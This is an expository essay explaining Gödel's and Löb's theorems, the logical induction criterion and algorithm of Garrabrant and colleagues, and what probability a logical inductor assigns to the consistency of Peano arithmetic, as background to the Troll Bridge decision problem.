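# Logical induction, the consistency of arithmetic, and the Troll Bridge problem

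## Proof, consistency and Löb's theorem

Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences before anyone has proved or refuted them. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and three co-authors introduced it in *Logical Induction* (2016). Troll Bridge is a decision problem in which an agent can profit by crossing a bridge, and crossing is safe unless the agent's reasoning is unsound. The agent cannot prove that its reasoning is sound, but it may still assign a high probability to this. The question is whether a sensible probability is enough to lead it to cross.

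### Peano arithmetic and its consistency

"Reasoning" here means proof in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axiom system for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A few of its axioms give the basic rules for addition, multiplication and "the next number". For instance, x + 0 = x, and 0 is not the next number after any number. The rest are instances of induction, one for each property that the language of arithmetic can express. If 0 has the property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. A proof in PA is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a rule of logic. A machine can check whether a given list is a proof. "PA proves X" means that some proof in PA ends in X.

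A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. In classical logic, every sentence follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent PA would prove every sentence, including 0 = 1. Soundness is a stronger property. A system is sound if every sentence it proves is true of the natural numbers. Nearly all mathematicians believe that PA is sound.

A sentence is independent of PA if PA proves neither the sentence nor its negation. Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, from 1931, guarantees that if PA is consistent, some sentences are independent of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains that the theorem concerns what one particular system proves, and that some other system always proves the unproved sentence, if only by taking it as an axiom. The theorem therefore doesn't show that there are truths nobody can ever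 prove, as people often think.

The independent sentence that matters for Troll Bridge is about PA itself. PA only has sentences about numbers, so Gödel gave every formula and every list of formulas a code number. Arithmetic can then express "the list with code n is a proof of the formula with code m" as a relation between two numbers. The notation □X stands for the arithmetical sentence "some number codes a proof of X in PA", and ⊥ stands for 0 = 1. The consistency sentence Con(PA) is ¬□⊥, which means that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA.

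Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that PA, if consistent, does not prove Con(PA). His proof uses a sentence G for which PA proves "G if and only if ¬□G". Suppose PA proved G. Then it would prove □G, since one can write down the code of the proof and check it in PA. It would also prove ¬□G, which is equivalent to G. That is a contradiction, so a consistent PA does not prove G. This argument can be carried out inside PA, so PA proves that Con(PA) implies ¬□G, and therefore that Con(PA) implies G. If PA also proved Con(PA), it would prove G, which is impossible if PA is consistent.

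Showing that PA does not prove the negation of Con(PA) takes a separate argument and a stronger assumption, that PA is sound, meaning that it proves nothing false. The negation is □⊥, the claim that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1. If PA is sound, it is consistent, so no such number exists. The claim is then false, and PA does not prove it. Consistency alone would not be enough for every system. Adding ¬Con(PA) to PA as a new axiom gives a system that is consistent, because a contradiction in it would amount to a proof of Con(PA) in PA, yet this system proves its own inconsistency. Soundness distinguishes PA from such systems. So, if PA is sound, Con(PA) is true and independent of PA.

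None of this casts doubt on the consistency of PA, which set theory easily proves. But an agent gains little by switching to set theory, because the same theorem applies there. If the consistency of set theory is added as an axiom, the enlarged system still can't prove its own consistency, and the same holds for any further system the agent adopts. As *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* points out, such a proof would be no evidence of consistency anyway, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency.

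### Truth, proof, and proof of provability

Three claims are easy to confuse: X; PA proves X; and PA proves □X, meaning PA proves that PA proves X. All three hold when X is an ordinary theorem, such as that there are infinitely many primes, so such examples don't show how the claims differ.

Con(PA) is true but PA does not prove it, so a true statement need not be provable in PA. If PA is sound, then X is true whenever PA proves X. Even without soundness, if PA proves X, then PA proves □X, because we can compute the code of the actual proof and PA can verify the computation. Conversely, if PA proves □X and PA is sound, then □X is true, so a proof of X exists. Without soundness, this inference can fail. For example, the system from above, PA plus ¬Con(PA), proves that there is a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, although no such proof exists.

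A consistent system can assert the existence of a proof that doesn't exist because its axioms hold in "nonstandard models" as well as in the natural numbers. These models contain all the ordinary numbers and further elements larger than every one of them. In some of them □⊥ is true, because one of the extra elements satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of 0 = 1". The axioms don't rule out such an element, although it corresponds to no finite list of formulas that anyone could write down or check.

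### Löb's theorem

The conditional □X → X means that if PA proves X, then X. If PA is sound, this is true for every X, but PA does not prove all of these statements of its own reliability. In 1955 Martin Löb showed that **if PA proves □X → X, then PA proves X.** PA therefore proves the conditional only in what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* calls the trivial case, where X is already a theorem and so anything implies it.

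Löb's theorem answered a question Leon Henkin had posed three years earlier. Henkin considered a sentence H that is equivalent to its own *provability*, whereas Gödel's G is equivalent to its own unprovability. PA proves "H if and only if □H", and Henkin asked whether PA also proves H. It does, though the equivalence seems at first to be compatible with either answer. The equivalence implies □H → H, and by Löb's theorem, PA proves H if it proves □H → H.

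The proof resembles Curry's paradox, which starts from the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose the sentence is true. Then the conditional holds, and so does its "if" part, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists. But that is the sentence itself, so it is true, and Santa Claus exists. Arithmetic avoids this paradox because its language cannot define truth. It can define provability, and with "provable" in place of "true" the argument works except for the step from □X to X. The hypothesis of Löb's theorem supplies that step.

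The full argument uses three facts about □:

- (a) If PA proves A, then PA proves □A.
- (b) PA proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Given a proof of A → B and a proof of A, join them and add B as a last line.
- (c) PA proves □A → □□A. This is fact (a) turned into a theorem of PA, and checking it takes about a dozen tedious pages.

Suppose, then, that PA proves □X → X. Gödel's technique for building self-referential sentences yields a sentence S for which PA proves "S if and only if (□S → X)". PA then proves each of the following:

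1. □S → □(□S → X), from the equivalence for S, by (a) and (b).
2. □S → (□□S → □X), from line 1 by (b).
3. □S → □X, from line 2 and (c).
4. □S → X, from line 3 and the supposition that □X → X.
5. S, because line 4 is the right-hand side of the equivalence for S.
6. □S, from line 5 by (a).
7. X, from lines 4 and 6.

The argument feels circular, and S is certainly self-referential, but every line follows from earlier ones and the supposition enters once, at line 4.

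Gödel's second theorem follows from Löb's theorem when X is ⊥. Con(PA) is the sentence ¬□⊥, which is equivalent in propositional logic to □⊥ → ⊥. If PA proved Con(PA), it would therefore prove □⊥ → ⊥, and by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1.

Conditionals of this form are stronger than they look. Goldbach's conjecture is the unsettled claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Most mathematicians would readily grant that if PA proves the conjecture, the conjecture is true. Yet a proof of that conditional *in PA* could be extended, by the seven lines above, to a proof of the conjecture itself. Similarly, PA refutes 2 + 2 = 5, so if PA also proved "if PA proves 2 + 2 = 5, then 2 + 2 = 5", it would prove that PA has no proof of 2 + 2 = 5, and hence that PA is consistent.

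Standard logics of knowledge take "if someone knows A, then A" as a basic principle, and we tend to carry it over to "prove". But PA does not let us assume that □X implies X, a limitation that Arbital's *Löb's theorem* describes as a problem of self-trust. If someone finds a special reason, based on what X is about, why a proof of X would make X true, and can formalize that reason in PA, then they have proved X. Such a proof is called a Löbian proof. In the essay *Troll Bridge*, X is the claim that crossing leads to disaster, and the agent's source code provides the special reason.

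Löb's theorem applies only if PA *proves* □X → X. If □X → X is merely true, or someone finds it overwhelmingly likely, it doesn't follow that PA proves X. This distinction will matter when we discuss probabilities.

### Why ordinary probability theory does not fit

An agent that cannot prove Con(PA) might reasonably settle for a probability. The obvious place to look is ordinary probability theory, applied to sentences instead of events. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives the usual conditions. A tautology has probability 1. Logically equivalent sentences have equal probability. And for any A and B,

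P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

Suppose we also give the axioms of PA probability 1. Given those axioms, every theorem is equivalent to a tautology. So every theorem has probability 1 immediately, however long its shortest proof is, and every sentence that PA refutes has probability 0. Philosophers call this logical omniscience.

The theory handles Con(PA) itself well enough. Yuan cites a theorem, which he attributes to Haim Gaifman, that probabilities satisfy these conditions exactly when they come from spreading probability over the models of the axioms and letting P(A) be the total weight of the models in which A holds. Since Con(PA) holds in some models of PA and fails in others, its probability can be 0.99, 0.5, or any other value from 0 to 1. So an omniscient reasoner can be uncertain about the consistency of arithmetic, though not about any question that PA settles.

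Real reasoners are often uncertain about such questions. Yuan's example is the 10^100th digit of π. PA settles which digit it is, so all the models agree. An omniscient reasoner would give that digit probability 1 and the other nine probability 0. The rest of us would give each digit probability 1/10, which seems right even though nobody has proved that the digits of π are evenly distributed. Likewise, a mathematician who has not yet tried dividing a huge number N by anything may put the probability that it is prime at about 1/ln N.

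The theory's account of learning is also wrong. In it, an agent learns by conditioning, which means taking some sentence as given and rescaling the probabilities of everything else. If the agent comes to accept Con(PA), conditioning rules out the models in which □⊥ holds. But when the agent proves a difficult theorem, conditioning on it changes nothing, because the theorem already had probability 1. Critch's slides *Logical Induction* (2016) give an example in which probabilities should change without any new observation. The probability that the tenth digit of √10 is 7 should start at about 10%, then drop to 1% and to 0% as the reasoner calculates.

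The assumption is present even when the evidence is ordinary. To update on an observation by Bayes' rule, you need to know how probable each hypothesis makes that observation. LessWrong's *Logical Uncertainty* notes that this requires knowing what the hypothesis implies.

Omniscience is probably a harmless idealisation for many purposes, but it is a poor fit for an agent that searches for proofs about its own behaviour and acts on what it has found so far, because an omniscient agent has no search left to do. It is also impossible for any program to achieve. A program can list the theorems of PA one by one, but no program can sort all sentences into two groups, with every theorem in one and every refutable sentence in the other. A program that computed omniscient probabilities would be able to sort them this way.

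The classic defence of the conditions, due to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, is that if your probabilities violate them, a bookmaker can offer you a set of bets that you will accept and that lose you money for certain. But to make a certain profit from someone who assigns probability 1/10 to each possible value of a distant digit of π, the bookmaker must first compute the digit. Yuan concludes that protection against every such bookmaker is too much to demand of a reasoner who isn't omniscient. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) defines a logical inductor, roughly, as a reasoner protected only against bookmakers who can only compute efficiently and will not risk unlimited losses.

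## How a logical inductor sets its probabilities

A logical inductor is a sequence of price lists, one for each day. A share in a sentence X pays $1 if X is true and nothing if X is false, so a price of $0.75 on day 10 means that the inductor gives X a probability of 0.75 that day. Traders test these prices by buying or selling as many shares as they like at the listed price. To define when a trader beats the prices, we need a way to value shares in sentences that nobody has proved or disproved yet.

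### Proofs, worlds and traders

A deductive process supplies the market with a growing list of sentences, called D_n on day n. Each list is finite and contains the one before it, and a program can compute them all. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the process to a theorem prover for a theory that the reasoner trusts. In the standard example, D_n contains every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters.

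Most shares have no settled value on day n, and shares in Con(PA) never get one, because PA neither proves nor refutes it. So the definition values a trader's holdings in every "world" that the process has not yet ruled out. A world is any assignment of true or false to all sentences. It remains possible on day n if it makes everything in D_n true and follows the usual rules for "and", "or" and "not". This test is weak enough that a world in which Fermat's Last Theorem is false passes until D_n contains the theorem or sentences that imply it by these rules alone.

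Suppose a trader buys 10 shares in X at $0.20 and 10 shares in Y at $0.30, for a total of $5. At first the trader's net result could be anything from a $5 loss to a $15 gain. Then the process releases the sentence "X or Y". This rules out the worlds in which both are false, and in every remaining world the trader is at least $5 ahead, even if PA proves neither X nor Y. Con(PA) and its negation are such a pair. Traders can therefore profit from bad prices for Con(PA), even though no share in it ever pays out.

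For each day, a trader supplies an order stating how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell. The order may depend on all prices so far, including that day's, but a tiny change in a price must make only a tiny change in the order. This continuity is required because the day's prices and orders depend on each other. Take a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below $0.50, which can be built with the same technique as Gödel's sentence G. If a trader bought at every price below $0.50 and sold at every other price, it would trade the sentence at every price. A continuous strategy that switches from buying to selling must do neither at some price in between. Garrabrant and Benson-Tilsen prove that, given a sequence of such sentences, one for each day, the price a logical inductor assigns to each sentence on its day converges to $0.50.

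Finally, a trader is efficiently computable if some program produces its order for day n in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in n, such as n² or 5n³.

### The criterion

Let T_i be a trader's trade on day i, including the cash it pays or receives, and let W(T_1 + … + T_n) be the value of everything it holds after day n in the world W. Now collect these values over all days and all surviving worlds:

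{ W(T_1 + … + T_n) : n ≥ 1, and W survives day n }

The trader exploits the market if this set is bounded below but not bounded above. A market meets the logical induction criterion if **no efficiently computable trader exploits it**. A logical inductor over a given deductive process is any computable market that meets this criterion.

For example, suppose a market prices 1 + 1 = 2 at $0.50 forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the sentence first appears on the list on day t, the trader has never lost more than $0.50 × t in any surviving world. From day t on, the trader is certain to gain $0.50 on every share, so its value grows without limit and the market fails the criterion.

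The ordinary Dutch book condition, which Ramsey and de Finetti used to defend probability theory, is much stricter than the logical induction criterion about prices on any single day. Suppose X and "not X" both cost 40 cents. A bookmaker who buys one of each pays 80 cents and is sure to collect a dollar, so these prices are irrational by the ordinary standard. A logical inductor can list them for the first thousand days, but not forever, because a trader that bought the pair every day would make 20 cents each time. Changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor.

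The new condition is, however, stricter in one respect. A Dutch book has to win in every possible outcome, but a trader can exploit a market without ever being sure of a profit, as long as its possible losses are limited and its possible gains are not. The essay *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* finds two requirements in the criterion. It forbids prices that allow a profit in all worlds, and it also forbids severe underpricing, which would let a trader buy shares at little risk and stand to gain without limit in some world.

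According to the same essay, some trader can exploit a market that lists, from day 1, the prices a logical inductor approaches in the limit, even though one would expect these to be the best prices available. The essay suggests that the criterion may therefore be too strong, and that it seems to restrict how traders and prices behave on the way to the limit instead of the limit itself.

### The algorithm

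Garrabrant and Benson-Tilsen give a program that satisfies the criterion, even though the program must withstand infinitely many traders at once. It merges all the traders into one and then chooses prices at which that trader makes almost no profit.

The algorithm first needs a list of all efficient traders. No program can tell in general whether another program always runs in polynomial time, so the algorithm pairs every program with every polynomial and uses the polynomial as a time limit. On day n, it runs each program for at most the number of steps given by its polynomial at n. If the program finishes with a valid order, the algorithm uses that order. Otherwise, the order for that day is to do nothing. Every efficient trader appears on this list, and on day n the algorithm uses only the first n entries.

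The algorithm can't just add up the traders' orders, because one trader's losses could hide another's gains. Instead, it makes a copy of each trader for each budget of $1, $2, $3 and so on. Before each trade, it shrinks the copy's whole order if necessary, so that the loss in any surviving world is no more than the money the copy would have left in that world. Once the original trader's holdings have fallen to minus the budget in a world that survived at the time, the copy never trades again. A trader that exploits the market has some limit on its losses, so a copy with a large enough budget trades exactly as the original does.

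The algorithm then adds all the copies together into one trader, giving the k-th trader's copy with budget b the weight 2^(−k−b). With these weights, the copies can lose at most $2 in total. So if any copy has unlimited gains, the combined trader does too, because it receives a fixed fraction of those gains and can lose no more than $2 on the other copies.

The remaining step is to find the prices. Any list of prices for the sentences that the combined trader deals in can be turned into a new list by adding to each price the number of shares the trader would order at those prices, counting sales as negative, and then replacing anything above 1 by 1 and anything below 0 by 0. Adding shares to dollars is odd, as the paper notes, but it works. Since the trader's orders vary continuously with the prices, so does the new list, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this procedure leaves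 at least one list unchanged.

At such a fixed point, the combined trader either orders no shares in a given sentence, buys them at $1, or sells them at $0. A share bought for $1 can't make a profit, and neither can a share sold for $0, so the day's trade gains nothing in any world.

Brouwer's theorem gives no method for finding the fixed point, so the algorithm tries one list of fractions after another until it reaches one at which the combined trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, whichever world is true. Over all days these gains add up to no more than $1, and the combined trader therefore doesn't exploit the market. If any efficient trader exploited the market, the combined trader would too, so no efficient trader does.

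### An illustration with invented numbers

The following example is a simplified illustration with three traders and one sentence, X, which PA proves. The deductive process releases X on day 4. Each trader has a single copy with a budget of $6, and the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. At price p:

- Low orders 10 × (0.3 − p) shares, so it buys below $0.30 and sells above.
- High orders 10 × (0.9 − p) shares.
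- Wait orders nothing until the process releases X, and from then on it orders 40 shares a day at any price.

As in the real algorithm, the second trader joins on day 2 and the third on day 3.

| Day | X released? | Low | High | Wait | Price of X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no trade | not yet in | not yet in | $0.30 |
| 2 | no | sells 2 | buys 4 | not yet in | $0.50 |
| 3 | no | sells 2 | buys 4 | no trade | $0.50 |
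| 4 | yes | sells 7 | sells 1 | buys 40 | $1.00 |

On day 1 only Low is present, so the price is $0.30, at which Low makes no trade. On day 2 the combined order is 5 × (0.3 − p) + 2.5 × (0.9 − p), which is zero at p = 0.50. At that price Low sells 2 shares and High buys 4. After weighting, each trade is one share, so they cancel. After day 3, Low is $2 behind if X is true and $2 ahead if X is false, while High is $4 ahead if X is true and $4 behind if X is false.

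On day 4, the worlds in which X is false are ruled out. Wait's 40 shares count as 5 after weighting, and the combined order becomes 8.75 − 7.5p. This is positive at every price up to $1, so the price stops at $1. Wait pays $40 for shares worth $40, so it makes no profit, but its order has moved the price. High keeps its $4, which the criterion allows because it forbids only unlimited gains.

Without Wait, the price would have stayed at $0.50 after the proof, and Low would have lost $1 a day. By the end of day 7, Low would have lost all of its $6 and stopped trading. High alone would then have held the price at $0.90 forever, even though X is a theorem. A trader who bought a share every day at that price would gain 10 cents on each one, with no limit on the total, so a market built only from Low and High is not a logical inductor.

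### What the budget rule allows after a proof

Wait could place its large order because the budget rule counts losses only in surviving worlds. Before day 4, a copy with a budget of $1 could have bought at most 2 shares at $0.50, since it would lose the whole dollar if X were false. After the release of X, X is true in every surviving world. A share bought at $1 or less then can't lose money, so the rule allows an order of any size, even a billion shares on a $1 budget.

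*passing troll bridge*, an essay on the bridge problem, describes what a trader can do with this freedom. The trader waits for the proof, names the largest number it can, and buys that many shares. That number grows doubly exponentially with the day. Squaring 2 n times in a row gives 2^(2^n), which already has 309 digits when n is 10. The trader's weight is a fixed fraction, so purchases this large soon make up for it.

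The budget rule does limit traders who sell a proved sentence, because selling at price p loses 1 − p per share in every surviving world. To hold the price at $0.90 against a weighted order for 1,000 shares, the sellers would have to lose a total of $100 in a single day. Against the orders that *passing troll bridge* considers, they would run out of money at any price noticeably below $1.

So with this algorithm, the price of a sentence jumps almost to 1 once such a trader detects a proof of it. Respecting proofs means giving probability 1 to whatever has been proved and 0 to whatever has been refuted. The criterion by itself requires this only in the limit, and a stricter budget rule would slow the jump. But if a proof of X changes the price of X at once, it also affects any agent that acts on that price. The Löbian proof against crossing the bridge depends on this effect.

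### What the criterion guarantees

Everything in this part holds for any logical inductor over PA, whatever algorithm produced it, provided that PA is consistent.

The price of each sentence converges to a limit. If it didn't, a trader could exploit the swings. Suppose, for example, that the price of X falls below $0.40 infinitely often and rises above $0.60 infinitely often. A trader buys one share when the price is below $0.40, sells it when the price is above $0.60, and starts again. Each round earns more than 20 cents. The trader never owns more than one share, so its possible losses are bounded while its gains grow without bound, which contradicts the logical induction criterion.

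The trader doesn't have to predict when the price will turn. It needs only the two thresholds, which can be written into its program, and the list of efficient traders contains a program for every pair of fractions. The trader's purchases have to vary continuously with the price, so it buys a growing fraction of a share as the price drops towards $0.40. The limit of one share keeps its possible losses bounded. A trader that bought 10 shares, sold them, then bought 100 and then 1,000 would profit on every round, but its possible losses would grow without limit, so it would not count as exploiting the market.

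In the limit, a logical inductor's prices obey the laws of probability. Theorems of PA get 1 and refutable sentences get 0. If PA proves that X and Y can't both be true, the limit for "X or Y" is the sum of the limits for X and Y. Each law has its own trader, which waits until the process has released the relevant theorem and the prices have nearly settled, then buys whatever is underpriced and sells whatever is overpriced every day. The limiting prices therefore form a probability distribution over the worlds consistent with PA, which the ordinary theory requires from the start. This doesn't determine the limiting price of Con(PA).

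Limit coherence alone does not require a program to give a theorem high probability before finding a proof. A program could give every sentence probability 0 until it found a proof, then switch to 1, and it would be right about every theorem in the limit. The result that Garrabrant and Benson-Tilsen call provability induction covers the probabilities a logical inductor assigns before it finds a proof. Suppose an efficient program writes down a sequence of sentences X_1, X_2, X_3 and so on. If PA proves every one of them, the probability the inductor gives X_n *on day n* approaches 1 as n grows. If PA refutes every one of them, that probability approaches 0.

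The market can learn to price a provable sentence near $1 long before its proof is found. Suppose a very slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input. PA can't prove this in general, but it can prove the claim for any particular input, which we can call X_n for input n, with a proof that traces the program's full run. X_n is quick to write down, but the run that confirms it may not finish until long after day n. Once n is large enough, the market still prices X_n near $1 by day n. If the price kept falling below $0.95, a trader could buy a share each time and make at least 5 cents on it when the proof arrived. The paper compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of the earlier ones.

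Further properties, including a form of calibration, follow from the criterion by similar arguments. A good part of the case for the criterion is that it yields these properties even though the algorithm was designed to meet only two demands, that a program can compute the prices and that no efficient trader can exploit them.

### How slow it is

The algorithm is computable but impractical to run. Each day it searches blindly through lists of fractions, and for each list it has to work out the combined trader's gain under every assignment of true and false to the sentences involved. Garrabrant and Benson-Tilsen say they don't intend it for practical use. They compare it to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that weighs every computable hypothesis and that no program can carry out exactly. The logical induction algorithm also can't be directed to work on a particular question,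 such as Goldbach's conjecture.

Another limitation is that the guarantees all concern the long run, and no program can compute in general how long that is, however fast the computer. Suppose a program could compute, for each sentence and each margin, a day after which the sentence's probability stays within the margin of 1 if the sentence is a theorem. Then we could decide whether PA proves X by running two searches side by side. One looks for a proof of X. The other looks for a margin and a day, later than the one computed for that margin, on which the probability of X is below 1 by more than the margin. If X is a theorem, only the first search succeeds. If it isn't, the probability of X has a limit below 1, so only the second succeeds. But no program can decide which sentences PA proves, so no program can compute these days either.

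The logical induction criterion would still hold if every price up to day 100 were nonsense, so an agent that consults its prices on that day can't tell from the theorems alone whether they are reliable yet.

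## What probability a logical inductor gives to the consistency of arithmetic

Suppose the deductive process lists the theorems of PA and nothing else. The probability a logical inductor gives Con(PA) converges, as it does for every sentence. If PA is sound, the process never lists Con(PA) or its negation, and the limit lies strictly between 0 and 1. The logical induction criterion doesn't narrow the limit much further. With the same deductive process, one logical inductor can converge to 0.9 or above and another to 0.1 or below.

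### Why the limit is neither 0 nor 1

This follows from a theorem that Garrabrant and Benson-Tilsen call non-dogmatism. A sentence's limiting probability is above 0 if PA does not refute the sentence, and below 1 if PA does not prove it.

To see why the price of Con(PA) can't go to 0, consider a trader with one dollar. It buys a share when Con(PA) costs less than 50 cents, another when the price is below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. All these purchases together cost less than $1, so the trader can't lose more than that. If the price went to 0, the trader would go on buying shares forever. PA doesn't refute Con(PA), so on every day some surviving world makes Con(PA) true, and in that world each share is worth a dollar. The trader's possible gains would therefore have no limit, and it would exploit the market. (As before, the exact version of the trader buys gradually.)

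The price can't go to 1 either, because then the price of the negation, □⊥, would go to 0, and the same trader could buy shares in □⊥ instead. PA doesn't prove Con(PA), so worlds in which □⊥ is true are never ruled out either. They correspond to the nonstandard models of PA described earlier.

This argument doesn't depend on Con(PA) being true. It applies equally to Con(PA) and its negation, and it falls far short of determining a probability for either. If the price sank to 0.001 and stayed there, the trader would buy nine shares and hold them forever. Its best possible gain would be less than $9, which the criterion permits.

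Non-dogmatism also concerns only the limit. Under Cromwell's rule, which the statistician Dennis Lindley named, a reasoner should avoid probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 except for logical truths and falsehoods, since updating by Bayes' rule can never change them. A logical inductor can break this rule on a given day. It might assign Con(PA) probability 0 on day 23 and later raise it, which a reasoner who only updates by Bayes' rule could not do.

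### The Occam bounds

A stronger theorem ties the margin to how complex the sentence is. Let κ(X) be the length in bits of the shortest input that makes a fixed universal computer print X, and let P∞(X) be the limiting price of X. For each logical inductor there is a positive constant C such that, for every sentence X:

- P∞(X) ≥ C × 2^(−κ(X)) if PA does not refute X.
- P∞(X) ≤ 1 − C × 2^(−κ(X)) if PA does not prove X.

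The theorem's bounds don't give a usable range for Con(PA), even though it is a fairly short sentence. For example, if κ were 1,000 bits, then even with C equal to 1 the bounds would only place the limit between about 10^(−301) and 1 − 10^(−301), and the theorem gives no value for C. The value of κ also depends partly on an arbitrary choice of universal computer. We could choose one that prints Con(PA) on a one-bit input, and the theorem would still hold, with a different C.

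For any single sentence, then, the Occam bounds add nothing to non-dogmatism, which already guarantees some margin. They are informative across sentences because the same constant applies to all of them, so the guaranteed margin at most halves with each extra bit of complexity.

A related result, uniform non-dogmatism, covers infinite lists of sentences. If a program can list sentences that are jointly consistent with PA, then their limiting prices are all above some fixed positive number. One such list, if PA is sound, starts with Con(PA), continues with the consistency of PA plus Con(PA), and so on. Let X_n be the conjunction of the first n claims in this list. The limiting price of X_n may fall as n grows, but it stays above a fixed positive number. An inductor that has seen only theorems of PA therefore gives positive probability to all the claims being true together.

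### Finite claims about consistency

A logical inductor's probability for Con(PA) stays below 1, even though its probability for each finite version gets close to 1. A finite version is the claim that no proof of a contradiction in PA has m or fewer symbols. A program could test this claim by going through every string of up to m symbols, and PA can formalise the test. So if PA is consistent, it proves the claim for each particular m.

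The theorem called belief in finitistic consistency says that if PA is consistent, then for any computable function f, the price on day n of "no contradiction in PA within f(n) symbols" approaches 1. This holds even if f grows so fast that no computer could ever finish checking for contradictions within f(10) symbols. Writing the sentence down requires only the definition of f, not its value, so the result follows from provability induction.

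A parallel result, called "learning not to anticipate halting", concerns programs. Consider a program that searches for a contradiction in PA and halts if it finds one. If PA is consistent, the program runs forever, but PA can't prove that it does. The inductor's probability that the program halts therefore has a limit above 0. But for any function f chosen in advance, its probability on day n that the program halts within f(n) steps goes to 0. So on a late day n, nearly all the inductor's remaining doubt about PA's consistency is about contradictions that would take more than f(n) steps to find.

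These finite claims, even taken all together, do not logically imply Con(PA). Suppose a reasoner gives 0.6 to Con(PA), 0.1 to a contradiction of at most a million symbols, and 0.3 to □⊥ with no contradiction that short. If a search through the first million symbols finds nothing, the probability of Con(PA) rises to 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. Longer searches can raise it further. But some of the remaining probability belongs to worlds that no search can rule out, where □⊥ and every finite claim are both true because the "proof" of a contradiction has more symbols than any ordinary number.

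Two more theorems extend the result to other theories. *Belief in the consistency of a stronger theory* covers any consistent theory whose axioms a program can list. For example, if set theory is consistent, an inductor over PA will come to assign probability near 1 to the claim that set theory has no proof of a contradiction within f(n) symbols. Garrabrant and Benson-Tilsen point out that this is unimpressive on its own, since a program could assume that every theory is consistent until it found a contradiction.

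*Disbelief in inconsistent theories* is harder to satisfy. If an efficient program writes down a sequence of inconsistent theories, the price on day n of "theory n is inconsistent" goes to 1, even if the shortest contradiction would take far longer to find. The program that always assumes consistency does not have this property. The claim sets no limit on the length of the proof of a contradiction, but its price still goes to 1 because an inconsistent theory has a finite proof of a contradiction, which PA can verify.

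### Starting from a stronger theory

The simplest way to make an inductor certain of Con(PA) is to change its deductive process. A process for set theory, or for PA with Con(PA) as an extra axiom, eventually lists Con(PA), and the inductor's probability for it then converges to 1. If the new theory is sound, the probability that the inductor gives to the new theory's own consistency converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1.

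One can also condition on Con(PA) without changing the process. The conditional price of X is the price of "X and Con(PA)" divided by the price of Con(PA), capped at 1 because early prices can be badly incoherent. In the paper's example, a conjunction costs 12 cents while one of its parts costs 1 cent, which would give a conditional probability of 1,200%. The conditional prices still form a logical inductor over PA plus Con(PA). This theorem, called closure under conditioning, also applies to ¬Con(PA), because PA plus ¬Con(PA) is consistent too. Conditioning any logical inductor over PA therefore yields two others, one whose price for Con(PA) converges to 1 and one whose price for it converges to 0.

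Adding Con(PA) is probably reasonable for anyone who trusts PA enough to accept its theorems as true, since that trust already commits them to PA's consistency. But they trust PA because they understand its axioms as true statements about the natural numbers, and a list of theorems doesn't contain that reason.

### What calibration covers

A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the claims they give a probability of 80% turn out true. Garrabrant and Benson-Tilsen prove a version of this for logical inductors, but their theorem does not show that a price of 0.9 for Con(PA) is well calibrated.

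The theorem, *recurring calibration*, applies to any sequence of sentences that an efficient program can write down and that PA can each prove or refute. Suppose that, for infinitely many n, the inductor gives the nth sentence a probability between 0.79 and 0.81 on day n. (In the exact statement, sentences near the edges of the range count only partially.) If the share of theorems among the sentences with probabilities in that range converges, its limit is in the range. If the share doesn't converge, it still comes arbitrarily close to the range infinitely often.

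The paper gives an example in which the proportion of true sentences doesn't converge. The sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Those in each block are all true if a particular remote digit of π is even, and all false if it is odd. Anyone who can't compute these digits should give every sentence a probability of 0.5. But if the sentences in the block of 1,000 are true, at least 90% of all sentences up to the end of that block are true. If the next 10,000 are false, the proportion falls to 10% or less. On most days the proportion is far from 0.5, even though 0.5 is the best forecast available.

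A forecaster can also fake calibration. If its 80% claims come true too rarely, it can label a few certainties 80% to raise the average. The unbiasedness theorems address this by letting an efficient rule, which may depend continuously on the prices, assign each day a weight between 0 and 1, with an infinite total. The error for each sentence is its price minus its outcome, which is 1 if PA proves the sentence and 0 if PA refutes it. Under *recurring unbiasedness*, the weighted average of these errors comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often, and if it converges, it converges to 0. *Unbiasedness from feedback* guarantees convergence to 0, but only if the days with positive weight are far enough apart for a program to work out each outcome before the next prediction is due.

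All of these theorems require PA to settle every sentence in the sequence, so they don't apply to Con(PA). Their scoring of a price depends on whether PA proves the sentence, so Con(PA) would count as a failure even though it is true. Dropping the requirement wouldn't help much, since one sentence makes no difference to a long-run average. Listing Con(PA) again every day wouldn't provide a track record either, because all the entries would share a single outcome, which PA never settles.

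A price of 0.9 for Con(PA) is not backed by a record of how often similar claims turned out to be true. PA proves that some weak theories are consistent, and it refutes the consistency of every inconsistent theory. But PA does not settle the consistency of consistent theories at least as strong as itself, and those are the cases most like Con(PA). Finite claims, such as "no contradiction in PA within f(n) symbols", do have a track record, so an inductor can be calibrated about them.

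### What can still move the price

Although no theorem of PA settles Con(PA), theorems that relate it to other sentences can change the probability a logical inductor gives it. For example, PA proves that if set theory is consistent, then so is PA, so the limiting probability of Con(PA) is at least as high as that of the consistency of set theory.

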